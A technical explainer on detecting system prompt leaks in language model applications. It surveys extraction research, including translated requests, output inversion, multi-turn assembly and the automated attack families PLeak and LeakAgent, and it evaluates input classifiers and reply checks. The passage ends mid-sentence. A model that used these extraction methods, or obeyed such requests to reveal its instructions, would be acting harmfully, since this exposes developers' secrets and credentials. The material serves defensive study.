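# Detecting System Prompt Leaks in Language Model Applications

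## What a system prompt leak is and where it can be detected

A system prompt is the text that a developer places in a language model's context, before the user's messages, to set the model's role, its rules and the tools it may use. Users normally don't see it. A system prompt leak occurs when the application's replies disclose parts of it that the developer wanted to keep private. Leak detection means catching this from either users' messages or the model's replies. Leaks are common. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extracted the system prompts of more than 80% of 1,200 applications on commercial platforms.

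### Why a model can repeat its instructions

Suppose a travel agency has a chat assistant whose system prompt limits discounts to 12% and allows them only after the customer has turned down the list price. A customer asks whether the agency can lower the price of a trip to Lisbon.

The model receives far more than that one line. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how an application assembles the context from the system prompt, the conversation so far, the user's message, retrieved content and tool output. Here the retrieved content might be a catalogue page on Lisbon hotels, and the tool output might be a price from the booking system. The application puts the system prompt at the start of the context for every query, so the discount rule is present each time the model answers.

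Labels such as "system", "user" and "tool" identify each piece of the model's input. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) point out in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that these labels are conventions and do not separate the pieces in the model's architecture. All the pieces arrive as one stream of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model has to learn in training which of them carry authority. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token.

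The arithmetic of generation shows why this matters. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, sets it out: given the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the model computes a probability for each possible next token,

$$P(y_{N+1} \mid y_1, y_2, \dots, y_N),$$

then appends one token and repeats the step. The system prompt is part of $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Nothing in the calculation puts it off limits, so a continuation that copies the discount rule is always possible, and training can only make it unlikely.

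Developers train models to resist leaks by rewarding them for ranking system instructions above user requests. This helps, but not reliably. Serpa and colleagues planted a random 16-character code in the system prompt and had an AI agent, steered by a human researcher, try to get each model to reveal it. Of 363 models, 296 revealed the code at least once. The remaining 67 provide little evidence that models can resist, since the researchers list 50 of them as still pending and discarded the other 17.

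### Leakage and its neighbours

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language model applications, identifies the danger as the sensitive information that a system prompt may contain. Nayan and colleagues define leakage as an outsider's unauthorized reconstruction of protected instructions from the model's outputs. Their definition is more useful for detection because a program can search the outputs for protected text, meaning the parts of the system prompt whose disclosure the developer wants to detect. A discount rule would count as protected text, but a line telling the assistant to be friendly hardly needs guarding.

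People often lump leakage together with three other problems.

- Prompt injection makes a model carry out a task other than the one its developer set. In the example that Serpa and colleagues give, an application built to summarise a book writes a cheesecake recipe instead, and no secret comes out.
- Jailbreaking gets a model past its safety rules, as when a user obtains instructions for a violent act that the model would normally refuse to write.
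- Leakage of training data comes from the model's learned parameters, as Gu explains, and not from the context. A model that recites a stranger's phone number from a web page it saw in training would do so with an empty system prompt.
- A system prompt leak is the travel assistant telling a customer about the 12% ceiling.

Attackers often use injection to cause a leak, but Nayan and colleagues warn that success at one of these aims does not prove success at another. By the same reasoning, a filter's good performance on jailbreaks does not show that it works on leaks.

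Prompt extraction is a deliberate attempt to recover the system prompt by querying the application. A leak is one possible outcome, although some authors use the terms interchangeably. Many attempts fail, and leaks can also happen without an attacker. For example, the travel assistant may leak part of its prompt by explaining to an honest customer why it cannot offer a lower price.

### From anecdote to measurement

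*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) introduced "prompt leaking" to the research literature as one of two attacks on applications built on GPT-3. The other, "goal hijacking", made the model print text chosen by the attacker. Across 35 application prompts, the best hijacking attack succeeded 58.6% of the time and the best leaking attack 23.6%. Changing the wording of the leaking request raised its success rate from 2.9% to 23.6%, an early hint that a detector built on a fixed list of phrases would work poorly.

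System prompt leaks came to public attention in February 2023, when Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to print its initial instructions one day after Microsoft had presented it (Ars Technica, *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack*, 2023). Willison (2023), a developer who had helped to popularise the term "prompt injection", reproduced some of the instructions, including one to decline requests for the chatbot's rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

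A second student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list but did so by posing as a developer at OpenAI, which suggested that the model had not made the text up. Microsoft later confirmed that the list was genuine. Liu's first query stopped working within days, but he found another that worked.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, turned von Hagen's kind of cross-check into a method and systematically measured how often extraction succeeds on eleven language models. They sent up to 105 extraction queries per secret prompt. A small trained model then estimated which result was most likely to be correct, because independent extractions that agree are probably not invented. They had chosen the secret prompts themselves, so they could check every guess. They counted a guess as an exact match if it contained every sentence of the prompt,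 and as an approximate match if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the same order, even with other tokens in between.

The test prompts were 500 machine-written task instructions, 200 opening messages from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 153 role descriptions like those developers use as system prompts. Averaged over the three sets, the success rate for approximate extraction ranged across the eleven models from 67.9% of prompts (Alpaca-7B) to 95.2% (Llama-2-chat-70B). The rate was 87.5% for GPT-3.5 and 86.0% for GPT-4, even though both keep the system prompt formally separate from the user's text. On the role descriptions, the set closest to real applications, the rate was at least 76.5% for every model.

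Exact matches were much rarer, ranging from 42.5% to 74.1%. Vicuna-1.5-13B had the lowest rate, although it leaked 94.2% of prompts by the approximate measure. Much of that gap can come from trivial differences such as spacing or capitalization, and a detector that requires exact copies would miss the same cases. All eleven models are long out of date, but the results of Serpa and colleagues suggest that the weakness persists in newer models.

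### Four forms of leak

The plainest leak is verbatim: the travel assistant prints the discount rule word for word, perhaps with a friendly sentence in front.

The rule can also come out reworded or translated. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which evaluates a leak detector called LeakGauge, tests this case separately as "semantic leakage". Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it on Bing Chat. Their request failed in English, probably because Microsoft was filtering out replies that repeated the prompt, but a Japanese version produced text that translated back into what looked like the whole prompt. The prompt they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet by way of French lacked three sentences that were in a public version and had one that wasn't. Because extractions in several languages agreed with each other, they thought it plausible that the developer had since updated the prompt.

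An outsider can sometimes infer a prompt from ordinary answers that don't disclose any of it. A rival of the travel agency could ask for quotes on a few dozen trips and notice that the discount never exceeds 12%. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) automates this with output2prompt, a model that reconstructs a prompt from the replies to normal user queries. Its reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of 96.7 with the originals (a measure of closeness in meaning, with a maximum of 100), compared with 93.5 for an earlier method that needed the model's token probabilities. Output2prompt needs 64 replies, while *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs only five and no training. Such methods recover a prompt that works like the original, which is enough to clone an application. They should be no use for finding an access key, because a random string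 that doesn't affect the answers can't be inferred from them.

Finally, an attacker can assemble the protected text over several replies. One reply mentions a ceiling of 12%, and another, ten messages later, reveals that discounts are offered only after a refusal. Nayan and colleagues stress that each query in such a series may look like a normal request for clarification, and that the purpose is visible only when someone looks at the whole series.

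### Following a query through the application

The question about Lisbon passes several points at which a developer can place a detector.

Incoming text first reaches the edge of the application, where an input classifier can score it before the model runs. The classifier has no reply to examine and usually no copy of the system prompt, so it assesses what the user seems to want and cannot determine whether a leak will follow. A session detector runs at the same point but keeps the user's earlier queries and evaluates them together. Nayan and colleagues built a session detector and report that it cannot link several accounts that work together and that it misses attacks inside retrieved documents, because that text is not in the stream of user queries.

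The application then assembles the context, and the model writes its reply token by token. If the developer runs the model, or the provider passes the figures on, the probability of each token is available here. From these one can compute the log-likelihood of a reply $r$ of $n$ tokens in a context $c$, averaged over its tokens:

$$\ell(r \mid c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(r_i \mid c, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

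A model is far more likely to quote the discount rule when the rule is in its context than when it isn't, and a detector can test for that difference.

A reply check can examine the reply before it reaches the customer or while it is streaming. The simplest kind looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that the reply shares with the protected text. Another kind searches for a canary string, a unique marker that the developer has put in the system prompt and that should not appear in an answer.

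| Detector | Current query | Earlier queries | Protected text | Reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | yes | no | usually not | no | no |
| Session detector | yes | yes | usually not | no | no |
| Reply check, comparing texts | not needed | not needed | yes | yes | no |
| Reply check, using log-likelihood | yes | if in the context | yes | yes | yes |

No row of the table covers all four forms of leak. Comparing texts works well on verbatim copies, but a filter that looks for five-word overlaps will find none in a Japanese translation. If an attacker assembles the prompt from fragments in several replies, a check that examines one reply at a time may find too little in each. Inference from ordinary answers is the hardest form to detect, because the queries are normal and the replies are what the developer intended.

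When a detector fires, it also changes what the user sees. The application may refuse to answer, or it may write a new reply from a dummy prompt, a harmless substitute for the system prompt. A refusal can reveal information too. If the travel assistant refuses to answer whenever a customer mentions 12% but answers normally about 10%, the customer learns the ceiling without seeing the prompt. Security researchers call this a side channel, meaning observable behaviour, other than the content of a reply, that reveals protected information. An adaptive attacker, who changes later queries based on earlier replies and refusals, will look for such patterns.

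### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most detectors produce a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the application treats a query or reply as suspect. Suppose the travel agency receives 10,000 queries in a month, of which 100 are extraction attempts, and runs an input classifier on all of them.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
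| Harmless queries | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 90 of 288, or 31%. Precision is low despite the low false positive rate because harmless queries outnumber attacks by 99 to 1. With 10 attacks in the month instead of 100, and the same recall and false positive rate, precision would drop to about 4%.

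Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more attempts through. If the stricter setting flags 70 attempts and 20 harmless queries, precision rises to 78% and the false positive rate falls to 0.2%, but the number of missed attempts rises from 10 to 30.

A single summary score can hide a high false positive rate. *The Model's Tell* compares LeakGauge with a simpler scoring rule, which reached an F1 of 0.715 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1). The rule's false positive rate in the same test was 53%, so in a live application it would have blocked about half of honest customers.

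An input classifier's recall is the share of attempts it catches, including those the model would have refused anyway, while a reply check's recall is the share of actual leaks it catches. If the travel assistant leaks protected text in 20 of the 100 attempts and a reply check catches 18 of those leaks, the check's recall is 90%, the same as the classifier's. But both leaks the check missed showed protected text to a user, while the ten attempts the classifier missed may not have caused any leaks.

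## Deciding what has to stay hidden

A developer who wants to detect leaks first has to choose which text to protect, which could be the whole system prompt or a single line. Some security specialists would protect none of it, because they think a system prompt should never contain anything worth hiding.

### Is a system prompt a secret?

In its 2025 entry on leakage, OWASP advises that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. It argues that people who use an application for long enough can infer many of its rules from ordinary replies, so a protection that depends on nobody knowing those rules will eventually fail. OWASP considers the real fault to be that the developer stored a password in the prompt or let the model decide who may see which records.

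In one of OWASP's examples, a bank's chatbot has a system prompt that sets a limit of $5,000 a day on transactions and $10,000 on loans. OWASP warns that attackers who learn these limits could get around them, but that can happen only if the chatbot alone enforces them. If the bank's payment software rejects anything above $5,000, that figure doesn't need to be secret.

In the same entry, OWASP still recommends an independent system that inspects the model's output, and prefers this to an instruction in the prompt. This detector is then a backup for an application that would remain secure even if its prompt leaked.

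OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list on August 3. The new edition renames the risk "Hidden Context Exposure" and moves it from seventh place to eighth, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review of the changes by the security company Invicti. A vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and records of real incidents count for one-quarter, so eighth place mostly reflects how much practitioners worry about such leaks.

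The new name matters more than the new rank because hidden context includes everything the application gives the model but not the user, such as retrieved policy documents and descriptions of the tools the model can call. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, from the security training company SecureFlag, describes a case in which an attacker obtains only the tool descriptions. The attacker gets no passwords but learns each tool's name and inputs, and can use them to target later attacks. SecureFlag rates the severity of exposure from informational, when the context holds nothing relevant to security, to critical, when it holds credentials or when access control depends on its secrecy.

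OWASP still tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of this. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, summarises the advice as telling developers not to rely on hidden context as the only control on authorization. That wording still allows secrecy as an extra layer.

Developers have the strongest case for keeping a system prompt confidential when they can't move the valuable part out of it. Yang and colleagues compare the prompt to the core logic of an ordinary program and the model to the general-purpose engine that runs it. On OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe, the prompt largely determines how an application behaves. A competitor who copies it has most of the product, since anyone can pay to use a similar model.

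Exposed rules can also help an attacker. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, an AI coding tool, where an attacker who knew the prompt's logic could misuse a poorly protected URL-reading tool to steal configuration files. OWASP's argument applies here too, because the underlying flaw was the tool's poor protection. Still, developers rarely know about all the flaws in their software in advance, and a hidden prompt may give them time to find some.

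Software maintainers sometimes treat disclosure itself as a vulnerability. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, concerns Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations can run on their own servers. The server sent system prompts written by an administrator to any ordinary user's browser. The flaw is rated 6.5 out of 10 for severity, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. The entry cites OWASP's 2025 page in support, even though OWASP argues there that disclosure of the prompt is not the real risk. The prompts went from server to browser without passing through the model, so neither an input classifier nor a reply check would have detected the leak.

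### Developers who publish their prompts

Some of the largest developers have voluntarily given up part of this secrecy. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the core prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, including those for recent models, and the company updates it as the prompts change. The published prompt for Claude Opus 5 even includes the passage that prepares the model for cases where a safety mechanism sends it a question from a user who selected a different model.

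These publications are incomplete. In April 2026 Willison noted that they leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which he then got by asking Claude. In September he asked Claude about a section he could not find in the published text. Claude answered that the application adds separate blocks on memory, web search, file creation and other features, depending on which ones the user has switched on. Willison concluded that crucial portions remain unpublished. The list of blocks is Claude's own account of its context, but it fits what he found in April.

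xAI keeps the prompts of its Grok chatbot in a public repository, which a catalogue of code projects, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, still listed in May 2026. The company's stated reason, which Willison recorded in July 2025, is that users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. That month xAI blamed a run of antisemitic replies partly on an instruction telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Willison could not find the instruction in the history of the published prompts. He thought that xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand was clearly inadequate.

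The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared five companies in November 2025 and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading systems. Withholding the prompts did not keep them hidden. A Greek news report from May, in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), describes how Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, got the most popular chatbots to reveal their instructions, which ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words each. Most of the text concerned the chatbot's personality or company policy. One rule barred OpenAI's programming tool Codex from mentioning goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant to the question.

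A company like Anthropic loses little by publishing its system prompts, because a competitor who copies them still doesn't have Claude. A small developer who builds on someone else's model may have little to sell apart from the prompt. That large companies publish their prompts is therefore weak evidence that small developers can safely do the same.

### How often real applications leak

Yang and colleagues' June 2026 survey of 1,200 applications gives an idea of how well secrecy holds up in practice. They took 200 applications from each of six platforms: GPT Store, Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. Within each platform, they sampled by popularity, function and category. An automated program sent every application a set of extraction queries from open security communities, repeating each query ten times because a model's replies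 vary.

The researchers could not see the true prompts, so they could not directly check whether a model had leaked its prompt or made one up. They asked the application's developer when they could reach one. Otherwise, they required the suspected text to appear, with consistent meaning, in at least seven of the ten replies to the same query. Two researchers then read the logs independently, and the case counted as a leak only if both agreed.

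By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (88.7%) leaked. The rate ranged from 81.0% on one platform to 93.5% on another, but the researchers did not say which platform had which rate. Because they sampled equal numbers of applications from platforms of different sizes, 88.7% is not an estimate of the rate for all applications in use.

Agreement between replies is weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation. A model asked the same question ten times may invent the same answer each time, particularly if the application's purpose makes its instructions easy to guess. For example, almost any cooking assistant's prompt begins by telling the model it is a cooking assistant. Cross-checking replies to different queries, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

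How much the agreement proves depends on the text. The model can hardly have made up a long random access key that appears in all seven replies, but it could easily have invented the same general advice about being helpful seven times. The method also can't establish that a text is complete, because a model might leave out the same paragraph every time. The survey therefore counts applications that appear to have disclosed prompt content, but it can't measure how much of each prompt they disclosed.

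The test can also miss leaks. Text that appears in three replies out of ten fails the seven-in-ten test, although an attacker needs only one. This makes differences between platforms hard to interpret, because leaks from a platform whose models vary their replies more would fail the test more often, and the platform would look safer. But these errors would have to be very large to overturn the main finding that most of the applications leaked.

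About 52% of the leaking applications had a prompt that told the model not to disclose its instructions. That figure alone doesn't show whether such an instruction helps, because the researchers could not read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak. But the leakage rate among applications with the instruction was at least about 80%, since about 553 of them leaked and at most 136 did not. A developer who relies on such an instruction is poorly protected, so the same paper proposes AREA, a method that increases the model's attention to the instruction, and tests it on LeakBench, a set of prompts and attacks.

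### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues also classified what came out. The counts in the last column follow from their percentages.

| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developer's personal data | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
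| Internal safety rules | 0.8% | 8 or 9 |

Task logic means the instructions that make the application do its job, and in every case they were enough to rebuild or clone the application. Workflow details include the names of internal procedures and the inputs that tools expect. The knowledge-base content came from private documents attached to the application, and the personal data included developers' phone numbers and home addresses.

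The researchers consider access secrets the most severe category. The developer of one popular travel planner had put a key for Amap, a Chinese map service, in the prompt so that the assistant could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. The internal safety rules came mainly from one platform and described how the underlying model should resist jailbreaks and injection. Knowing these rules would help an attacker design queries that avoid them.

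These figures partly settle the dispute over secrecy. OWASP is right that keys and passwords don't belong in a prompt, and they appeared in only about 17 applications. But every leaking application disclosed its task logic, which has to be in the prompt for the model to follow it. OWASP's advice to move sensitive material elsewhere therefore doesn't help developers who want to keep their task logic secret.

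The platforms did not agree on how serious the leaks were. All six acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties, while the other four assigned no severity. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety problems fit poorly into a bug bounty programme, because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. Developers can't count on these platforms to prevent leaks.

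### Sorting a shop assistant's prompt

Suppose an online camping gear shop has an assistant with four instructions in its system prompt. For each instruction, the shop can remove the text, enforce the rule in ordinary code, accept that customers may see it, or use a detector to detect when it leaks.

| Instruction in the prompt | Decision |
|---|---|
| Track parcels through the courier's service with this API key. | Remove |
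| Offer up to 15% off if a customer hesitates over the price. | Enforce in code, and watch with a detector |
| Delivery is free above €60 and takes three to five working days. | Accept disclosure |
| Be friendly and brief, and avoid exclamation marks. | Accept disclosure |

An API key is a password that lets one program use another company's service. Whoever has it can use the courier's service in the shop's name from any computer, so even a detector that catches 99 leaks in 100 is not good enough, because a single leak is enough for someone to misuse the key. The model doesn't need the key. It only has to request a parcel's status by number, and the shop's server can add the key when it forwards the request to the courier. The shop should also replace the key, because earlier conversations may already have exposed it.

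The discount ceiling creates two separate risks. The first is that a persistent customer might talk the assistant into a 40% discount. The shop can block such a sale in its checkout software, which would reject any price below €170 for a €200 tent. The customer will still be annoyed if the assistant has already promised €120, so the assistant should have the pricing software approve each offer before mentioning it. A leak detector would not help, because a customer can get an excessive discount without seeing any of the prompt.

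The check at checkout doesn't stop customers from learning that a 15% discount is available. Suppose the shop sells 100 of these tents and 20 buyers negotiate the full discount. The shop takes €19,400. If everyone learns the maximum discount and every buyer asks for it, the shop takes €17,000, which is €2,400 less. That loss is unpleasant but survivable, and one customer who learns the figure costs the shop at most €30 on a tent. A detector that misses some leaks is still worth having for this kind of secret.

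The shop could instead take the ceiling out of the prompt and let the pricing software choose each offer. The assistant would then negotiate less skillfully, without the limit in its context. The tool's description must also omit the ceiling, because listing 15% as the maximum input would put the number back in the context. SecureFlag recommends keeping authorization requirements out of tool descriptions for this reason.

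Customers need to know the delivery rule, and the shop presumably prints it on its website. If the protected text included the rule and 2,000 of the month's replies correctly quoted it, the detector would raise 2,000 false alarms. But if the assistant had instructions to offer free express delivery only to customers who complain twice, the shop would have the same reason to watch for those instructions as for the discount.

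The instructions on tone can stay in the system prompt. Customers see the tone in every reply, and the wording of the instructions is of no use to an attacker. A developer on Poe who has spent months writing a convincing character would want to hide the character's instructions on tone, because they are the product. The developer can't move them into ordinary code, and the model needs them to play the character, so a detector is the main option left.

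Most of the other content in the survey is easier to sort. A developer's home address should be removed from the prompt. Before retrieving private documents, the application's code must check whether the user may read them. Safety rules that the model has to follow must stay in the prompt, but a detector can check the output for them.

For the shop, the protected text is one sentence about discounts. Checking for only that sentence avoids many false alarms, but its most valuable part is a number, and "15%" will also appear in harmless replies, such as one telling a customer how much lighter one tent is than another.

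## Screening what users send

The camping shop now has one sentence to protect, and it can first act when a customer's message arrives. An input classifier then has to judge from the message alone whether the customer is trying to extract the prompt.

### From a message to a risk score

An input classifier is usually a small language model that labels text instead of generating it. The larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a free download from Meta, has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while chat models commonly have billions.

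To build a classifier, developers take a general language model and fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on queries already labelled harmless or malicious. For each new query the model computes two numbers, $z_h$ for harmless and $z_m$ for malicious, and a standard formula turns them into a risk score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_h} + e^{z_m}}.$$

With $z_m = 2$ and $z_h = -1$, the score is about 0.95. The application blocks the query if the score exceeds the developer's chosen threshold, perhaps 0.8. In the example on Meta's developer page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and a message that tells the model to ignore its instructions scores 1.000.

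Cloud services tend to offer a few sensitivity levels instead of a numeric threshold. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists None, Low, Medium and High, and the developer can choose to block a suspect query or only record it. In Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the most sensitive level flags text with even a slight sign of a violation. Google Cloud says this level may suit injection and jailbreak detection, where a miss can do serious harm, but warns against it for general content because it would block too much harmless text. A shop that records flagged queries for a few weeks before blocking any can find out how many honest customers each setting would stop.

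Adjusting the threshold can't fix a badly trained classifier. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for the larger version of its classifier, compares that version with its predecessor on a private benchmark of English jailbreaks. The new version scored a random attack above a random harmless query 99.8% of the time, up from 98.7%. The difference was much larger when the threshold was set so that 1% of harmless queries raised an alarm. The old version then caught 21.2% of attacks, and the new one caught 97.5%. The old version had given a few harmless queries such high scores that the threshold had to be set above the scores of most attacks. Meta attributes the improvement to an extra training penalty that discourages the model from fitting its harmless examples too closely.

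### What five screens look for

Of five widely used screens, only Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails lists system prompt leakage as a target. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced the feature in November 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) and restricts it to the Standard tier, according to its *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. The feature covers user prompts designed to reveal the system prompt, the developer's instructions or other confidential configuration. AWS's examples include a polite request for the assistant's instructions, so a prompt can qualify even if the user isn't trying to override anything.

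According to AWS, Bedrock's content filters, which include the leakage category, can examine both prompts and replies. But AWS defines leakage by what the user sends, so developers shouldn't assume that the filter compares replies with the system prompt. AWS also warns that prompt attacks often resemble system instructions, so such a filter could flag a developer's own system prompt if it checks the whole assembled context.

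Meta defines the target of Prompt Guard 2 more narrowly, as text that explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions. If a customer politely asks the assistant to repeat everything above the conversation, the correct label under that definition is "benign", because the request doesn't try to override any instructions.

Microsoft lists four classes of user attack for Azure's Prompt Shields: attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversations, role-play and encoded text. Extraction attempts often use one of these as a disguise, which Prompt Shields may detect, but a direct question about the instructions fits none of the four classes.

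Google Cloud promises that Model Armor will reduce leaks of sensitive intellectual property and personal data in prompts or replies. This comes close to covering system prompts, since for many small developers the system prompt is their intellectual property. However, the product can't identify that text unless the developer describes it. The product page, *Model Armor*, mentions sensitive data types that customers can define, which would suit a key with a fixed format better than a paragraph of instructions.

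LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from Protect AI, is the other screen that researchers often test. Nayan and colleagues describe it as a classifier that checks individual requests for injection, jailbreaks or malicious content.

| Screen | User text | Documents | Replies | Names prompt leakage as a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | yes | if the developer passes them in | not its purpose | no |
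| LLM Guard, as Nayan and colleagues describe it | yes | not mentioned | not mentioned | no |
| Azure Prompt Shields | yes | yes, and tool responses | no | no |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | yes | if the developer passes them in | yes | yes, in the Standard tier |
| Google Model Armor | yes | yes, including text in PDFs | yes | no, but names intellectual property |

Length and language limit these products too. Prompt Guard 2 reads 512 tokens at a time, so the developer has to split longer messages and scan each piece. Meta tested the 86-million-parameter version in eight languages, but Japanese was not one of them. In 2023, a request in Japanese got Bing Chat to disclose its prompt after a request in English had failed.

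### What a message leaves out

Suppose two customers of the camping shop send the assistant the same question, "Is there a limit to how much you can take off the price?" The assistant tells one that it can't discuss pricing rules and tells the other that the limit is 15%. An input classifier has to give both messages the same score because they are identical. It can estimate how likely a message is to cause a leak, but it can't detect whether the reply contained one.

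An input filter without a copy of the protected text can't recognise a query that comes close to the secret. If the system prompt sets a maximum of 15%, for example, only a detector that has the prompt could distinguish a customer who correctly guesses 15% from one who guesses 10%.

The third gap is text that reaches the model from somewhere other than the user's message. A customer might send the assistant a link to a rival's tent, and the linked page might contain a hidden request to print the system prompt. The customer's own message is harmless, and the customer may not know about the request. Microsoft covers part of this gap by scanning documents and tool responses as well as user text, but the developer has to turn those checks on at the right points. Microsoft's list of document attack classes also covers data theft, fraud and similar aims but does not mention the system prompt.

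But only input screening can stop a query before it reaches the model and causes a leak. The application then doesn't have to pay for a reply or withdraw one that is half streamed. Screening doesn't require access to the model's parameters or token probabilities, so the shop can use the same classifier with any model provider. The shop can also use an outside screening service without giving it the discount rule.

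Screening adds little delay. Meta measured 92 milliseconds for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 to process a full 512-token text on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and 19 milliseconds for a smaller version with 22 million parameters. At the same 1% false positive rate, the smaller version caught 88.7% of the English jailbreaks, while the larger one caught 97.5%. The smaller version also did clearly worse in other languages.

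### General screens against extraction queries

Nayan and colleagues tested how well two of these screens, Prompt Guard 2 and LLM Guard, recognise prompt extraction, and compared them with their own session detector, AdvGuard.

The attacks came from four published families. One is the set of extraction queries by Zhang and colleagues. PromptFuzz repeatedly alters known attack prompts to produce variants, a technique software testers call fuzzing. PLeak optimises its queries on shadow models, which the attacker controls and uses as stand-ins for the target. LeakAgent trains a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its queries make a target leak its system prompt.

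The harmless queries came from five public collections: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), film review sentences (SST-2), reading comprehension questions (SQuAD v2), general instructions (Dolly-15k) and the benign part of WildJailbreak. Each test combined one attack family with one collection, with one attack for every nine harmless queries. The table shows the range of recall across the five collections.

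| Attack family | Prompt Guard 2 | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 94.5–96.9% | 92.0–96.4% | 91.1–100% |
| PromptFuzz | 91.0–94.7% | 92.8–94.5% | 93.3–99.9% |
| PLeak | 56.7–57.4% | 77.3–78.5% | 94.4–98.7% |
| LeakAgent | 34.9–35.5% | 71.3–72.4% | 94.1–99.5% |
| False positive rate in all tests | 3.4–12.5% | 0.7–7.0% | 0–3.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 flags nearly all the simple requests but only about 35% of LeakAgent's. This fits its design, since Meta built it to detect explicit, known attack patterns, and an automated search isn't limited to those. A developer who tests a classifier on well-known extraction requests will therefore overestimate its recall against automated attacks.

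The comparison favors AdvGuard, because Nayan and colleagues trained it on prompt leakage data but ran the two general screens as released. They skipped Meta's recommended step of fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on each application's own queries. A developer can use the results to judge what to expect from an untuned product, but they don't establish that a classifier which scores one query at a time must miss LeakAgent's queries.

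Some of the figures also look inconsistent. A classifier that scores each query separately should have much the same false positive rate on Dolly-15k whichever attack the researchers mix in, but Prompt Guard 2's ranges from 3.9% to 12.5%. Different samples of harmless queries would explain a small difference, but hardly a threefold one. The paper's F1 scores don't match its other numbers. On Zhang and colleagues' attack queries mixed into GSM8K, AdvGuard has a recall of 99.95% and a false positive rate of 3.40%. With one attack for every nine harmless queries, that gives an F1 of about 87%, but the paper reports 98%. The recall and false positive rates are safer to use than the F1 scores.

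In a side test on ordinary jailbreaks, Prompt Guard 2 had a recall of 11% and a false positive rate of 99%, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's own results. The two labels may have been swapped, since reversing them would give more normal rates of 89% and 1%. This is a guess, but such an error in one test would be a reason for others to repeat the main comparison.

A separate experiment supports the main finding. Yang and colleagues ran the published version of DataSentinel, a leading prompt injection detector, on the 600 attack queries in LeakBench. It flagged about 230 of them (38.3%). The researchers attribute this to a difference between the two tasks. DataSentinel looks for inputs that steer the model towards an output of the attacker's choice, whereas a leakage query may simply ask what the model has been told.

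The explanation is plausible and fits Meta's narrow definition. It can't be complete, though, because one of the missed queries that Yang and colleagues print does tell the model to bypass its earlier prompts. They also don't give a false positive rate, so a lower threshold might have caught many more queries while keeping false positives acceptably low.

### Linking one user's queries

AdvGuard is based on the idea that someone trying to extract a prompt tends to ask for the same thing in many slightly different ways. It checks for that pattern in three stages before the query reaches the model.

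The first stage is an ordinary input classifier. Nayan and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a small open model from Microsoft, on examples of prompt leakage attempts. AdvGuard blocks any query that scores above 0.8, and harmless queries typically score between 0.05 and 0.40.

Queries that pass go into a similarity graph, a network in which each query is a point and a line, called an edge, joins two queries that resemble each other. To measure resemblance, a second small model converts each query into a list of numbers $\mathbf{e}$, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. AdvGuard then computes the cosine similarity between two embeddings:

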